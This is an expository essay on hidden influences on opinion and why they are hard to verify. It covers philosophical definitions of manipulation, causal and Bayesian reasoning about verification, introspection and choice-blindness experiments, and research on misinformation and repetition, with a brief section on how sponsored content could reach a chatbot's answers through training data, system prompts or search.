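# Hidden influences on opinion and why they are hard to verify

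## What a hidden influence is and what checking one requires

A hidden influence is a cause of someone's opinion where the person does not know about the cause itself, or about its source, selection or effect. Most examples are ordinary. Suppose a woman reads an online article about a proposed tax on sugary drinks. The article is well written, cites three studies and concludes that such taxes hurt poor families without making anyone healthier. She had no firm view before, and afterwards she opposes the tax. A soft-drink trade association paid for the article, and nothing on the page mentions the payment.

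The article may be right, and she might have come to oppose the tax anyway, after a conversation at work the following week. She may also misjudge how much the article mattered, since people are often wrong about what changed their minds. Philosophers have mostly asked what is wrong with cases like hers, while psychologists, statisticians and, more recently, AI researchers have worked more on how to establish that such a case occurred.

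### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

In the influential paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which means influencing people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and could not easily become aware of if they tried. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers reasons a person can weigh, and with coercion, which leaves only one acceptable option. Both of these are open, since even someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint knows why they are doing it. On this view, deception is one kind of manipulation among several, because people can be covertly influenced without being given a false belief.

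True statements can also be a hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's longer *Online Manipulation* (2019) describes a martini lover who ought not to drink. One group of friends parades fine martinis in front of this person. Another group, knowing that the person worries about gaining weight, posts articles on the calories in alcohol where the person will probably see them, and the person decides to stay sober. The articles could all be true, and the decision is a good one by the drinker's own standards. Susser and colleagues still count the articles as manipulation and the martinis as mere temptation, because only the friends who posted the articles hid what they were doing.

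The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had objected that hiddenness is too hard to define. Must a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because people can guess roughly why the warnings are there. But suppose the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to require the warnings, hoping to move smokers towards drink. The pictures and health facts would be the same, but the influence would be hidden, because people's usually reliable guess about the purpose of the warnings would be wrong. The soft-drink article has the same structure.

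Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that the whole approach is mistaken, and his counterexamples are hard to dismiss. In one, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who dislikes his daughter's plan to visit New York tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. She sees what he is doing but cancels anyway. In another, a marketing expert called Zaire notices more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and who profits, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

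Susser and colleagues reply that in open cases of this kind, the person either cannot resist the pressure, which makes it coercion, or can resist but does not, which means the person was swayed by bad reasons. That seems strained for Zaire. Nobody coerced her, and a fair amount of what people ordinarily call manipulation involves swaying someone with bad reasons.

Klenk also has an argument that does not depend on examples. If manipulation must be hidden, then a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops being a manipulator once the buyer notices, even by a lucky guess, although the salesman has done nothing different. Susser and colleagues can partly accommodate this, since their shorter paper treats attempted covertness as central and says only that the attempt *succeeds* when the target stays unaware. Klenk considers this weaker requirement and sees a significant drawback, since counting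 hidden influences would no longer be a way of counting manipulation.

Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and chooses a method without caring whether it will show that person any reasons there may be for doing so. He adds in a footnote that influence can also go unnoticed without being manipulative, as when a patient pays no attention to a nurse assisting in their operation.

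Philosophers still disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) says the covert-influence view explains well why manipulation seems hostile to reason, but objects that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are rather hard to miss. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, holds that philosophy still lacks a wide theory of manipulation. Definitions in AI research also vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) requires instead that the influence deliberately bypass or weaken the person's capacity to reason. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats hiddenness as a matter of degree and as one of several features, not all of which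 have to be present.

From here on, *manipulation* means influence that works other than by giving a person good reasons, and it can be open or hidden. *Hidden influence* keeps the sense it had at the start. It needs no manipulator and no intention (Susser and colleagues require one), and it may do no harm. Separating the terms helps with checking, because whether something influenced a person unseen is a different question from whether anyone wronged that person.

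### Four things to hide, four questions to ask

The trade association hid the *source* of the article, but it could also have hidden other things. If one of the three studies reports a figure that somebody invented, the *falsity* of a claim is hidden. If every sentence is true but the writer left out nine studies that found a benefit, the *selection* is hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that someone might manipulate people even with purely accurate information, through the choice of what to present. Finally, the *effect* is hidden if the reader knows all of this, including the sponsor and the omissions, but doesn't realise that the article turned her against the tax.

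These come apart in practice. A sponsorship label would tell her who paid and leave her no wiser about the missing studies. A fact-check would catch the invented figure and miss the sponsor. Someone who suspects a hidden influence on an opinion therefore has several things to find out:

1. Was the person exposed to it?
2. Who was behind it?
3. Did it change the opinion?
4. Did it push the way it did regardless of the truth?

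Exposure and authorship are questions about what happened, and records of both often exist, though they may be private. A server log can show that she opened the page, and a contract can show who paid. The contract is a record of *provenance*, which covers where a claim, text or dataset came from and who paid for, chose or altered it. *Inspectability*, the degree to which someone can find out what shaped an opinion and check it, depends on who is looking. The website's owner can quickly confirm her visit, but a researcher outside the company may have no way to.

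To know whether an article changed a reader's mind, we would have to know what she would have thought without it, and there is no record of that. A recent study of the US Food and Drug Administration has a similar limit. HealthDay's *FDA Patient, Consumer Reps Often Tied To Pharma-Funded Groups* (2026) reports that Genevieve Kanter and other researchers reviewed nearly 240 meetings of 12 expert committees that advise the agency, held between 2013 and 2022. In nearly 40% of the meetings, at least one patient or consumer representative had active ties to advocacy groups that drugmakers fund. In one in ten drug reviews, a representative's group received support from the maker of the drug under discussion. The ties were often undisclosed. The study is solid evidence that these ties exist, but it does not establish that they changed any votes. Kanter says only that it is reasonable to ask whether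 the relationships affect how representatives vote.

Susser and colleagues describe the same difficulty in philosophical terms. They call manipulation a "success concept", meaning that to show it occurred, an investigator has to examine both the influencer's intentions and the effect on the target's beliefs and actions. They think evidence of that effect may be impossible to get in many cases, so they mostly discuss manipulative *practices*, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

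The question about truth is needed because plenty of hidden influence is benign. Most adults cannot say who taught them that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it hardly matters, because the teacher would have named another city if the capital had been elsewhere. The trade association, by contrast, would have wanted an article against the tax whatever the research showed. Carelessness in Klenk's sense is closely related to this indifference, but he asks whether the method shows people reasons, while the question here is whether the message depends on the facts. Evidence on this question sometimes turns up. For example, an internal memo that set the article's conclusion before anyone had read the studies would be strong evidence that the message did not depend on them.

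### Why the effect on one person stays out of sight

Suppose a survey measures support for the tax from 0 to 100. Write Y_i(1) for the opinion that person i holds with the influence, and Y_i(0) for the opinion the same person would hold at the same moment without it. The *counterfactual effect* of the influence on that person is

Y_i(1) − Y_i(0).

Only one of the two quantities can be observed. The woman read the article, so a survey can record her Y_i(1), but not her Y_i(0), which is what she would have thought if she hadn't read it. She can only guess at that, and having read the article may affect her guess.

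A randomised experiment avoids this problem for groups by assigning people at random to read the article or not. The two groups would have had roughly the same average opinion if nobody had read the article, so the average among readers minus the average among non-readers estimates the average of Y_i(1) − Y_i(0). With enough people, the estimate can be very good.

This leaves a lot undetermined. For example, the article might affect a hypothetical group of 4,000 people, a thousand like each of the four in the table below, in two different ways.

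| Person | Support without the article | With it, if it moves everyone a little | With it, if it moves one kind of person a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Ben | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Carla | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Dev | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| Average | 55 | 45 | 45 |

Half of the 4,000, picked at random, read the article. Apart from chance variation, the non-readers' answers are split evenly among 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the readers' answers are split evenly among 30, 40, 50 and 60. The average effect is −10. Both accounts of how the article works predict exactly these data, down to the share of people at every score, so a larger experiment would not help to choose between them. If the article moves everyone a little, a reader who answers 50 is a Carla whose support for the tax it lowered by ten points, but if it moves only the Devs, she is a Ben whose support it did not change.

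The experiment does show that the article influenced some individuals at the edges of the score range. Nobody scores 30 without reading the article, so it must have moved any reader who does. Real surveys seldom have a score that occurs only among people exposed to the influence.

Asking everyone's opinion beforehand narrows the possibilities further, because the researcher can then compare people who started with the same opinion. It still doesn't tell the two versions apart here, because opinions drift even when nobody interferes with them. People answer the same question differently from one week to the next, and other news reaches them in the meantime. An earlier answer is a stand-in for Y_i(0), sometimes a decent one.

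Studies of persuasion use different scales, so researchers often express effects in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are. The non-readers above have an SD of about 11, so the ten-point drop is an effect of roughly 0.9 SD. If their SD were 25, the same drop would be 0.4 SD. When answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.9 SD moves someone from the middle of the group to below about four-fifths of it. An effect of 0.1 SD moves the same person past only about 4 people in 100. That is hardly noticeable in a conversation, but it could shift the vote share in an evenly split referendum by 4 percentage points. A group with an average effect of 0.1 SD may also include a few people like Dev.

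### How much a clue is worth

When nobody can run the experiment, a verifier has to reason from clues. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic, and it is simplest in odds:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the clue is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the woman initially sees a 10% chance that an interested party paid for the article, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then finds one paragraph that matches a trade-association briefing almost word for word. If this happens in 60% of paid articles and in 10% of unpaid ones, since hurried journalists copy briefings too, the likelihood ratio is 6. Multiplying her original odds by 6 gives odds of 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%.

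Then she notices that the page has no sponsorship label. If 70% of paid articles and all unpaid articles lack one, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 and the probability falls back to about 32%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that paid articles are equally likely to carry a label whether or not they copy briefings. If sponsors never used labels, the ratio would be 1, and the missing label would not change the probability.

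An influence is well hidden from someone when the clues available to her are about as probable with it as without it, which means their likelihood ratio is near 1. Her feeling that she made up her own mind is probably such a clue, because she would have it whether or not she was influenced.

The same arithmetic applies if the association is indifferent to the truth. If it would have bought the article whether or not drinks taxes work, the article is equally likely to exist in both cases, so its existence should not change her view of the tax. The studies it cites may still deserve some weight, but how much depends on how the writer chose them.

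### The parts of a language model

AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can carry hidden influences and pass them on to their users. Given a stretch of text, a model computes how probable each possible next fragment is. It writes by choosing a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers make a model by running it over *training data*, an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusting billions of numbers inside the model, called *weights*, to improve its predictions. Further training on sample answers and ratings shapes its manner and judgements. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use, and they contain no record of which documents led to a given answer.

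The model receives other text when someone uses it. The company that offers the chatbot usually supplies a *system prompt*, instructions that precede the user's message and are normally hidden from the user. The model may also search the web and receive the text of the pages it *retrieves*. Many models write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before the answer. Whether that passage reflects what produced the answer is a separate question.

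The soft-drink association could thus influence a chatbot's answer by filling the web with articles that end up in training data, paying the chatbot company for a sentence in the system prompt, or publishing a page that the search tool is likely to find. The user might read the same fluent paragraph about the tax in each case.

A model is easier to check than a person in one respect. Someone who controls its input can run the same weights with and without the suspicious sentence, many times each because the output varies by chance, and compare the results, which is impossible for the woman and her article. Ordinary users can't run this test themselves because they don't control the system prompt. If the influence came through the training data, the test would require a second model trained without the suspect text, and for the largest models that costs far more than an outside investigator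 can usually spend.

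## Why people misreport what changed their minds

The woman who read the soft-drink article will probably have an answer ready if someone asks why she opposes the tax. She might say that such taxes hurt poor families and don't make anyone healthier. If asked whether an article changed her mind, she may say no and mean it. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how far to trust answers like these.

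Much of the argument goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which claimed that people have little or no direct view of the mental processes behind their judgments. Someone explaining a judgment instead draws on everyday theories about what causes what, picks a plausible cause, much as a stranger would, and reports that. The report will be right if the real cause was conspicuous and plausible, and wrong if it was something nobody would think of, but the person arrives at it the same way in either case. Psychologists call a false explanation given in good faith a *confabulation*.

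### Shoppers, essay writers and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

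Ben Newell and David Shanks, in a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences, argue that the shoppers may have answered correctly. People look along a row from left to right, and they tend to favour the last thing they compare. If the last pair seemed at least as good as the others, then the shopper really did choose by judging quality, and position only determined the order in which she looked. This is a fair defence of the shoppers, but position still had a hidden influence on their choice. If the researchers had rearranged the row, many shoppers would have chosen a different pair from the same four, yet when asked, they denied that position had any effect.

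People can also fail to notice that their opinion has changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, who recorded people's opinions on a topic and a week later had some of them write an essay against their own view. The essay writers moved towards the position they had defended, as people tend to when they believe they freely chose to write such an essay. Bem and McConnell then asked everyone what they had thought the week before. The essay writers reported their new opinion as their old one, while a control group remembered its earlier answers accurately. Similarly, the woman might sincerely say that she had never liked the idea of a drinks tax.

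Other parts of the 1977 case are weaker. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments in which a manipulation changed how people behaved. In one, people afraid of snakes heard a recording that they took for their own heartbeat, which stayed steady while they looked at pictures of snakes. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds meant nothing, but they didn't describe themselves as less afraid. Most of the experiments in the review had this pattern. However, a blunt question about fear may be a poor measure of it. Nisbett and Wilson also asked the original investigators for the correlations between what people said and what they did, but only three still had the data, and all three correlations were close to zero.

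In another 1977 study, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the claim that people explain their own judgments with the same theories an outsider would use. Participants read a file about a woman applying for a job and rated how likeable, sympathetic and intelligent she seemed, among other things. The researchers varied whether participants read that she was attractive, had excellent grades, had been in a car accident or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants then said how much each fact had affected each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect someone's ratings.

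For most of the ratings, what participants said had influenced them closely matched the observers' guesses and bore little relation to the effects the researchers measured. The exception was intelligence, where participants were accurate, presumably because everybody knows that good grades make a person seem clever.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that agreement between participants and observers is a confounded test, because a participant who could see her own reasons perfectly would still agree with an observer whose theories happened to be right. This is a good objection for the intelligence ratings but a weaker one for the others, where participants and observers agreed on something false. Participants who saw their own reasons clearly would have had no cause to share an outsider's mistake. The article also argues that the 1977 data do not hold up under an analysis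 of *demand characteristics*, the cues in an experiment that lead participants to say what they think the researcher expects.

Another difficulty is that Nisbett and Bellows could measure only the average effect of the spilled coffee, while each participant was reporting on herself. Some may have been right about their own case even though the group as a whole looked wrong. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that participants did have some access to their reasons.

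### Choice blindness

None of these experiments can show that a particular person's explanation is false. A group at Lund University in Sweden found a way to do this with a technique from stage magic. They get someone to make a choice, secretly replace it with a different one and ask for the reasons. In their first experiment, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, and a card trick sometimes handed them the face they had rejected. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts that the researchers swapped 3 of 15 choices and that people did not comment on 87% of the swaps at the time. Some people justified their choice with features that only the face they had rejected had. The researchers named the effect *choice blindness*.

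Faces are one thing and moral convictions another, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the trick on a survey of moral opinions. They recruited 160 people walking through a park. The procedure went as follows:

1. The participant receives a two-page questionnaire on a clipboard and rates 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One of them might be that the government ought to be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.
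2. Some of the statements on the first page are printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. The sheet underneath carries the same statements with their meaning reversed.
3. When the participant folds the first page behind the clipboard, the slip sticks to a patch of stronger glue on the back and stays there.
4. The experimenter asks the participant to return to the first page, read three statements aloud and explain the ratings. Two of the three are now reversed, but the ratings haven't moved, so someone who wanted to forbid the monitoring appears to have wanted to permit it.
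5. The experimenter sums up the position ("so you do agree that...") to prevent misunderstandings, and records what the participant says.
6. Afterwards the experimenter asks a series of increasingly pointed questions about whether anything seemed odd, and finally reveals the trick.

Participants corrected a little under half of the reversals, usually by saying that they must have misread the question, but 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals. Hall and colleagues gave transcripts to three raters who didn't know the original answers and asked which side each speaker was defending. The raters agreed unanimously that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their stated view on at least one reversed item. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals.

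A year later the group published a political version, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013). The researchers had approached voters late in Sweden's 2010 election campaign. Each voter marked their voting intention on a line from left to right, then answered 12 questions on issues that divided the two main coalitions, such as petrol tax and unemployment benefit. Meanwhile the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet with answers that favoured the other side and stuck it over the first. Voters then explained several answers, helped to add up a score showing which coalition the answers matched, and marked their voting intention again.

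Voters corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. Only one of the 113 voters in the altered condition suspected that anyone had tampered with the sheet. In the end, 92% had a score that contradicted their original leaning, and all of them accepted it as theirs. Their acceptance is less surprising than it sounds, as Hall and colleagues partly concede, because the voters had watched the score being added up and had already let most of the altered answers stand.

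The study's figure of 48% open to switching coalition includes 12% who were undecided before and after, and another 6% who began undecided and then picked a side. Of the rest, 10% crossed over completely and 19% went from a definite position to being undecided. That is still a lot of change for the final weeks of a campaign, and a control group with unaltered answers hardly changed its views. But the researchers revealed the trick straight away, so nobody knows whether any of the changes would have lasted until polling day.

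*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) examines how long such changes last. In two experiments, a total of 372 people rated political statements on a tablet. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved across the midpoint of the scale. All participants had to read out and confirm each answer, and half also had to explain it. Everyone could press a button to change an answer. Participants rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week. The researchers told them about the altered answers only after the last rating.

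People corrected about half of the alterations, and their later ratings of those answers stayed close to the originals. When they accepted an alteration, their ratings moved towards it, and a week later between 41% and 47% of these answers were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original. Among unaltered answers, 12% to 17% had crossed the midpoint by then, a rough indication of ordinary drift.

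Giving reasons seemed to strengthen the effect, though the comparison was not clean. A week after accepting a false answer, people who had only confirmed it had moved about 10 points on the 100-point scale, while people who had also explained it had moved about 20.

The explainers had also corrected more of the alterations (roughly 55% against 45%), so the altered answers they accepted may have differed from those the other group accepted. Across all altered answers, the explainers moved only about 3 points further in the first few minutes, and the researchers could not rule out chance in either experiment. Talking for longer made no difference to the accepted answers either.

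The basic finding, that altering people's answers shifts their opinions, is better supported because the tablet picked at random which answers to alter. Across corrected and accepted alterations combined, altered answers moved 12 to 13 points more than unaltered ones within minutes, but only 5 to 7 points more after a week.

### Did people really not notice?

Someone who says nothing about a swap may have noticed it and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 64 people who chose between pictures on a computer. Before participants explained each choice, the screen showed the chosen picture again for five seconds, except in 8 of the 30 trials, when it showed the rejected one. The researchers measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. At the end they revealed the swaps and asked people to pick out the swapped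 pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

With colour photographs, participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. In a later memory test, they picked out 83% of the swaps they had not reported, with few false alarms. Ten of the 41 participants had never reported a swap, yet they did as well on the memory test as everyone else. Nine of these ten said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. Participants' pupils widened at swapped pictures whether or not they reported the swap.

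Participants who noticed a swap but said nothing knew what they had chosen, so the reasons they invented are not evidence of a failure of self-knowledge. This is a serious problem for the older studies, which mostly relied on participants to report swaps, but how far it extends is less clear. When Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, as in the first choice blindness experiment, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. The memory test is also indirect, since people can work out afterwards which picture they must have preferred. In addition, a computer that shows the wrong picture eight times looks faulty, while a sheet of paper with one's own marks on it does not. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to sleight of hand, but they see no reason why silent noticing should occur only on computers.

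| Experiment | What the researchers swapped | Swaps that people reported or corrected at the time |
|---|---|---|
| First face experiment | Chosen face, by card trick | 13% |
| Hall and colleagues, moral survey | Meaning of moral statements, on paper | 41% |
| Hall and colleagues, election study | Answers on campaign issues, on paper | 22% |
| Strandberg and colleagues | Political ratings, on a tablet | 48% and 50% |
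| Grassi and colleagues, photographs | Chosen picture, on a screen | 56% |
| Grassi and colleagues, faces | Chosen face, on a screen | 60% |

Silent noticing also does not easily explain the follow-up in the 2018 study, where participants gave shifted answers on a fresh form a week later. Someone who had spotted a false answer and politely played along would have no obvious reason to keep giving shifted answers. Grassi and colleagues suggest that such people change their minds when they see the alternative, and that their memory of the first answer then fades. That may well happen, but it would still mean that a false record had changed someone's opinion, which is close to what the Lund group claimed.

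Weak or absent opinions may be part of the reason people accepted reversals, but they can't be the whole explanation. Strandberg and colleagues found that people had been more confident about the answers they later corrected (70 and 77 out of 100 in the two experiments) than about those whose reversal they accepted (56 and 58). But in the moral survey, people missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had marked the very end of the scale. The unaltered answers in the 2018 study also hardly moved on average in a week, which one would not expect if people had been answering at random.

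The possibility that people deferred to the form is harder to dismiss. A sheet with their own marks on it is normally excellent evidence of what they said, and few people have encountered a questionnaire whose answers were secretly changed. Strandberg and colleagues describe accepting the false answers as a reasonable response to strange evidence. They point out that people's new ratings a few minutes later fell, on average, about halfway between the original answer and the false one, as if people had given the two equal weight.

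If that is right, choice blindness shows only that people who believe they hold a view can fluently give reasons for it that had nothing to do with how they came to it. It doesn't establish whether they do the same when nobody has tricked them. The Lund group found no differences in wording or emotion between reasons for swapped choices and reasons for real ones, and took this as a hint that ordinary explanations may be confabulations too. But the similarity could equally mean that people are good at arguing for a position, whether or not they remember how they came to hold it.

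The effect on votes may not hold elsewhere. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* used the same method in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident in the altered answers than in their genuine ones, even when they had accepted the alterations, so they seem to have retained some trace of the mismatch.

### How strong are influences that people don't notice?

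Newell and Shanks think that psychologists have been too quick to call influences unconscious. In their view, a good test of awareness comes soon after the decision, covers the information that drove it, and is sensitive enough to detect knowledge that people hold with little confidence. Many well-known experiments fall short because they ask one vague question at the end. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* raises a similar problem in research on people who miss an unexpected object while concentrating on something else. It warns that someone who saw something but wasn't sure of it may answer "no" to a yes/no question about noticing.

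In the 1980s, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon made a more constructive objection, arguing that people can report what passed through their attention, especially if they think aloud during a task or describe it immediately afterwards. Reports go wrong when the researcher asks about something the person never attended to, or asks *why* long after the event, because the person then has to infer the answer. Much of this is compatible with Nisbett and Wilson, whose shoppers had no reason to attend to position. The choice of question still matters, because people can answer "What did you read about the tax this week?" from memory but need a theory about their own thinking to answer "Did the article change your mind?"

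Some of the most striking reports of unconscious influence have not held up in later tests. In a famous 1996 experiment, students walked down a corridor more slowly after working on word puzzles with a theme of old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with automatic timing and found no effect. When they used stopwatches, the effect appeared only if the person holding the stopwatch expected it. In 2011, American researchers reported that a single glimpse of the US flag had moved people towards the Republican Party for up to eight months. A large replication project published by Richard Klein and colleagues in 2014 tested the flag's immediate effect on political views in dozens of samples and found essentially none.

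These failures are more relevant to how strong hidden influences are than to how well people know themselves. If glimpsing a flag doesn't affect people's politics, then someone who denies that it affected her is right, however well or poorly she understands her own mind. The failures aren't evidence about influences such as a persuasive article, which people read with full attention. The reader sees the message but may not know who paid for it or how much it changed her opinion.

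### The bias blind spot

Most people accept that advertising, party loyalty and self-interest distort opinions, but they tend to think this happens to other people. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the *bias blind spot* in 2002, after finding that people rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American. In one of their studies, students rated their own qualities, mostly as better than average, and then read that people commonly overrate themselves in this way. Only about a quarter conceded that their own ratings might be too high.

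Pronin and Matthew Kugler proposed in 2007 that people think they are less biased than others because they judge themselves by different evidence. To check themselves for bias, people look inward at their thoughts and intentions, find an honest effort to be fair, and conclude that they are unbiased. They judge others by behaviour, such as when a doctor takes a drug company's money and prescribes its drugs. People given access to another person's thoughts still considered themselves less biased, because they treated only their own thoughts as good evidence. Looking inward cannot reveal a bias that leaves no trace in conscious thought.

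Some people who claim to be less biased than average are right, but they can't tell whether they are by the method they use. Pronin and Kugler also found that participants stopped claiming to be less biased than others once they had learned how much of judgment happens outside awareness. Someone who has learned this will admit that she might be biased, but she still doesn't know which of her opinions are affected, and even an influence she knows about is difficult to correct for.

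### What a sincere denial is worth

The choice blindness studies allow a rough estimate of how much a participant's accepting an answer lowers the probability that it is false. In the 2018 experiments, two of the four answers on display were false, so each had a 50% chance of being false. Participants accepted about half of the false answers. If they accepted practically all of the genuine ones, which seems a safe assumption, acceptance has a likelihood ratio of about 0.5 and lowers the probability that an answer is false from 50% to 33%. In the election study, voters accepted 78% of the false answers. At that rate, acceptance would lower the probability only from 50% to about 44%.

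These participants could compare the false answer with the real one they had given minutes earlier. The woman who read the article can't make that kind of comparison, because she has no memory of the opinion she would have held without it. Her denial is more like that of the shoppers, nearly all of whom denied an influence that had plainly affected many of them. Suppose that 95% of readers whom the article influenced would sincerely deny it, as would 98% of readers whom it didn't influence. The likelihood ratio is then 0.97, so someone who was 50% sure that the article had changed the woman's mind should be 49% sure after hearing her deny it.

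Other things she says deserve more weight. She may say she never opened the page, and she would probably have noticed and remembered opening it. If she says a friend's bankruptcy turned her against taxes on small shops, that cause was both conspicuous and plausible, and Nisbett and Wilson would expect her to be right about such causes more often than not. Her confidence also counts for a little, since people in the 2018 study were more likely to notice false versions of opinions they had felt sure about.

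A likelihood ratio near 1 also means that her denial is no evidence that she was manipulated, because someone who had not been manipulated would say the same thing. Whether to suspect the article depends on other evidence, such as how much similar articles move readers in randomised experiments.

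## How false information persists after its source is forgotten or corrected

Suppose the soft-drink article used a made-up figure, saying that drinks taxes cost poor families a tenth of their food budget, and the website later withdrew the figure. The woman who read the article could check the figure if she remembered it and knew where it came from. But months later she may think she heard it on the radio, or forget it and keep only the impression that the tax is cruel. Even if she reads the correction and accepts it, she may go on reasoning as though the figure were true.

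### Losing track of the source

People usually learn a claim along with something about its source, but they don't always keep the two connected. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source. The trusted sources changed more opinions at first, but four weeks later most of that advantage had disappeared, partly because students had moved towards the views of the distrusted sources. In a 1953 experiment, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some listeners of the speaker three weeks after a talk, and the trusted speaker's advantage returned. It seems that people still knew who the source was but had stopped taking it into account when they thought about the topic.

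In *source confusion*, a person remembers a detail but attributes it to the wrong source. Much of the evidence comes from research on eyewitnesses. In 1978, Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed students slides of a car accident, with either a stop sign or a yield sign at the junction. The students then answered questions, one of which mentioned either the sign they had seen or the other one. Later they had to pick the slide they had seen from a pair. Of the students whose question mentioned the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question mentioned the wrong one.

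Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza objected in 1985 that many of the misled students may never have noticed the sign, in which case the question filled a gap without altering any memory. They asked people to choose between the original detail and one that nobody had mentioned, and misled people did about as well as everyone else. The objection is important to whether the question overwrites a memory, but it matters less to someone checking an opinion, because a person who reports something she read as something she saw is wrong about her source either way. In later experiments, researchers warned people that the written account might contain false details and asked them to report both what they had seen and what they had read, but people still sometimes confused the two.

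*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis, statistically combines the results of 433 studies, with 51,845 participants, on how misleading information changes people's reports of events they witnessed. It finds a substantial average effect.

Sometimes people forget the claim as well as its source. In 1995 Milton Lodge, Marco Steenbergen and Shawn Brau gave people campaign material about two fictional candidates and questioned them again up to a month later. Participants soon forgot most of the messages, but how much they liked each candidate still reflected what they had read. Lodge and his colleagues saw this as good news about voters, who had responded to the evidence even though they later forgot it. But if one of the messages had been false, a voter who had forgotten it could not have checked it.

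### Repetition

In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate the truth of 60 plausible but obscure statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. *That's just like, your opinion, man* quotes one of the false ones, "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Twenty statements appeared in every session, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of new statements stayed about the same. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. The usual explanation is that people find a statement easier to process the second time and mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

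Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, the largest summary of this research. They estimated the effect at 0.37 SD after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. For news headlines, the effect was only 0.17 SD, and the lower end of the margin of error was close to zero. The effect persisted when more than a week passed between the first reading and the test.

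Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that participants gave higher truth ratings to false statements they had seen before, including some that a later quiz showed they knew enough to reject. One such statement was that the short pleated skirt Scots wear is called a sari. Udry and Barber (2024) conclude in their literature review, *The illusory truth effect*, that repetition increases belief even in implausible claims, although Ye and colleagues note that it has not reliably done so for extremely implausible ones. A higher rating does not necessarily mean belief, since someone who moves from "definitely false" to "probably false" adds to the effect while still judging the statement false.

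Relying on familiarity can be reasonable. Ye and colleagues found that repetition raised ratings of true and false statements by similar amounts, so where true claims circulate more than false ones, people who trust familiar claims will usually be right. But the feeling doesn't indicate how the claim became familiar. If the woman has seen the food-budget figure five times, five researchers may have found it independently, or five websites may have copied the same press release.

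### What a correction leaves behind

People often go on relying on a claim even after they have read a correction and remember it. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert named this the *continued influence effect* in 1994. In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated one of Johnson and Seifert's experiments with 44 French speakers, who read 15 short messages about a warehouse fire.

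One group read in the sixth message that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and in the thirteenth that the closet had been empty. The other group read from the start that it was empty. Participants then answered six questions about the fire by dividing ten points among four possible answers, one of which relied on the paint and gas. The group that had read the false report gave the paint-and-gas answers an average of 21.7 of the 60 points, compared with 15.8 for the other group. The two groups did equally well on a memory test about the text.

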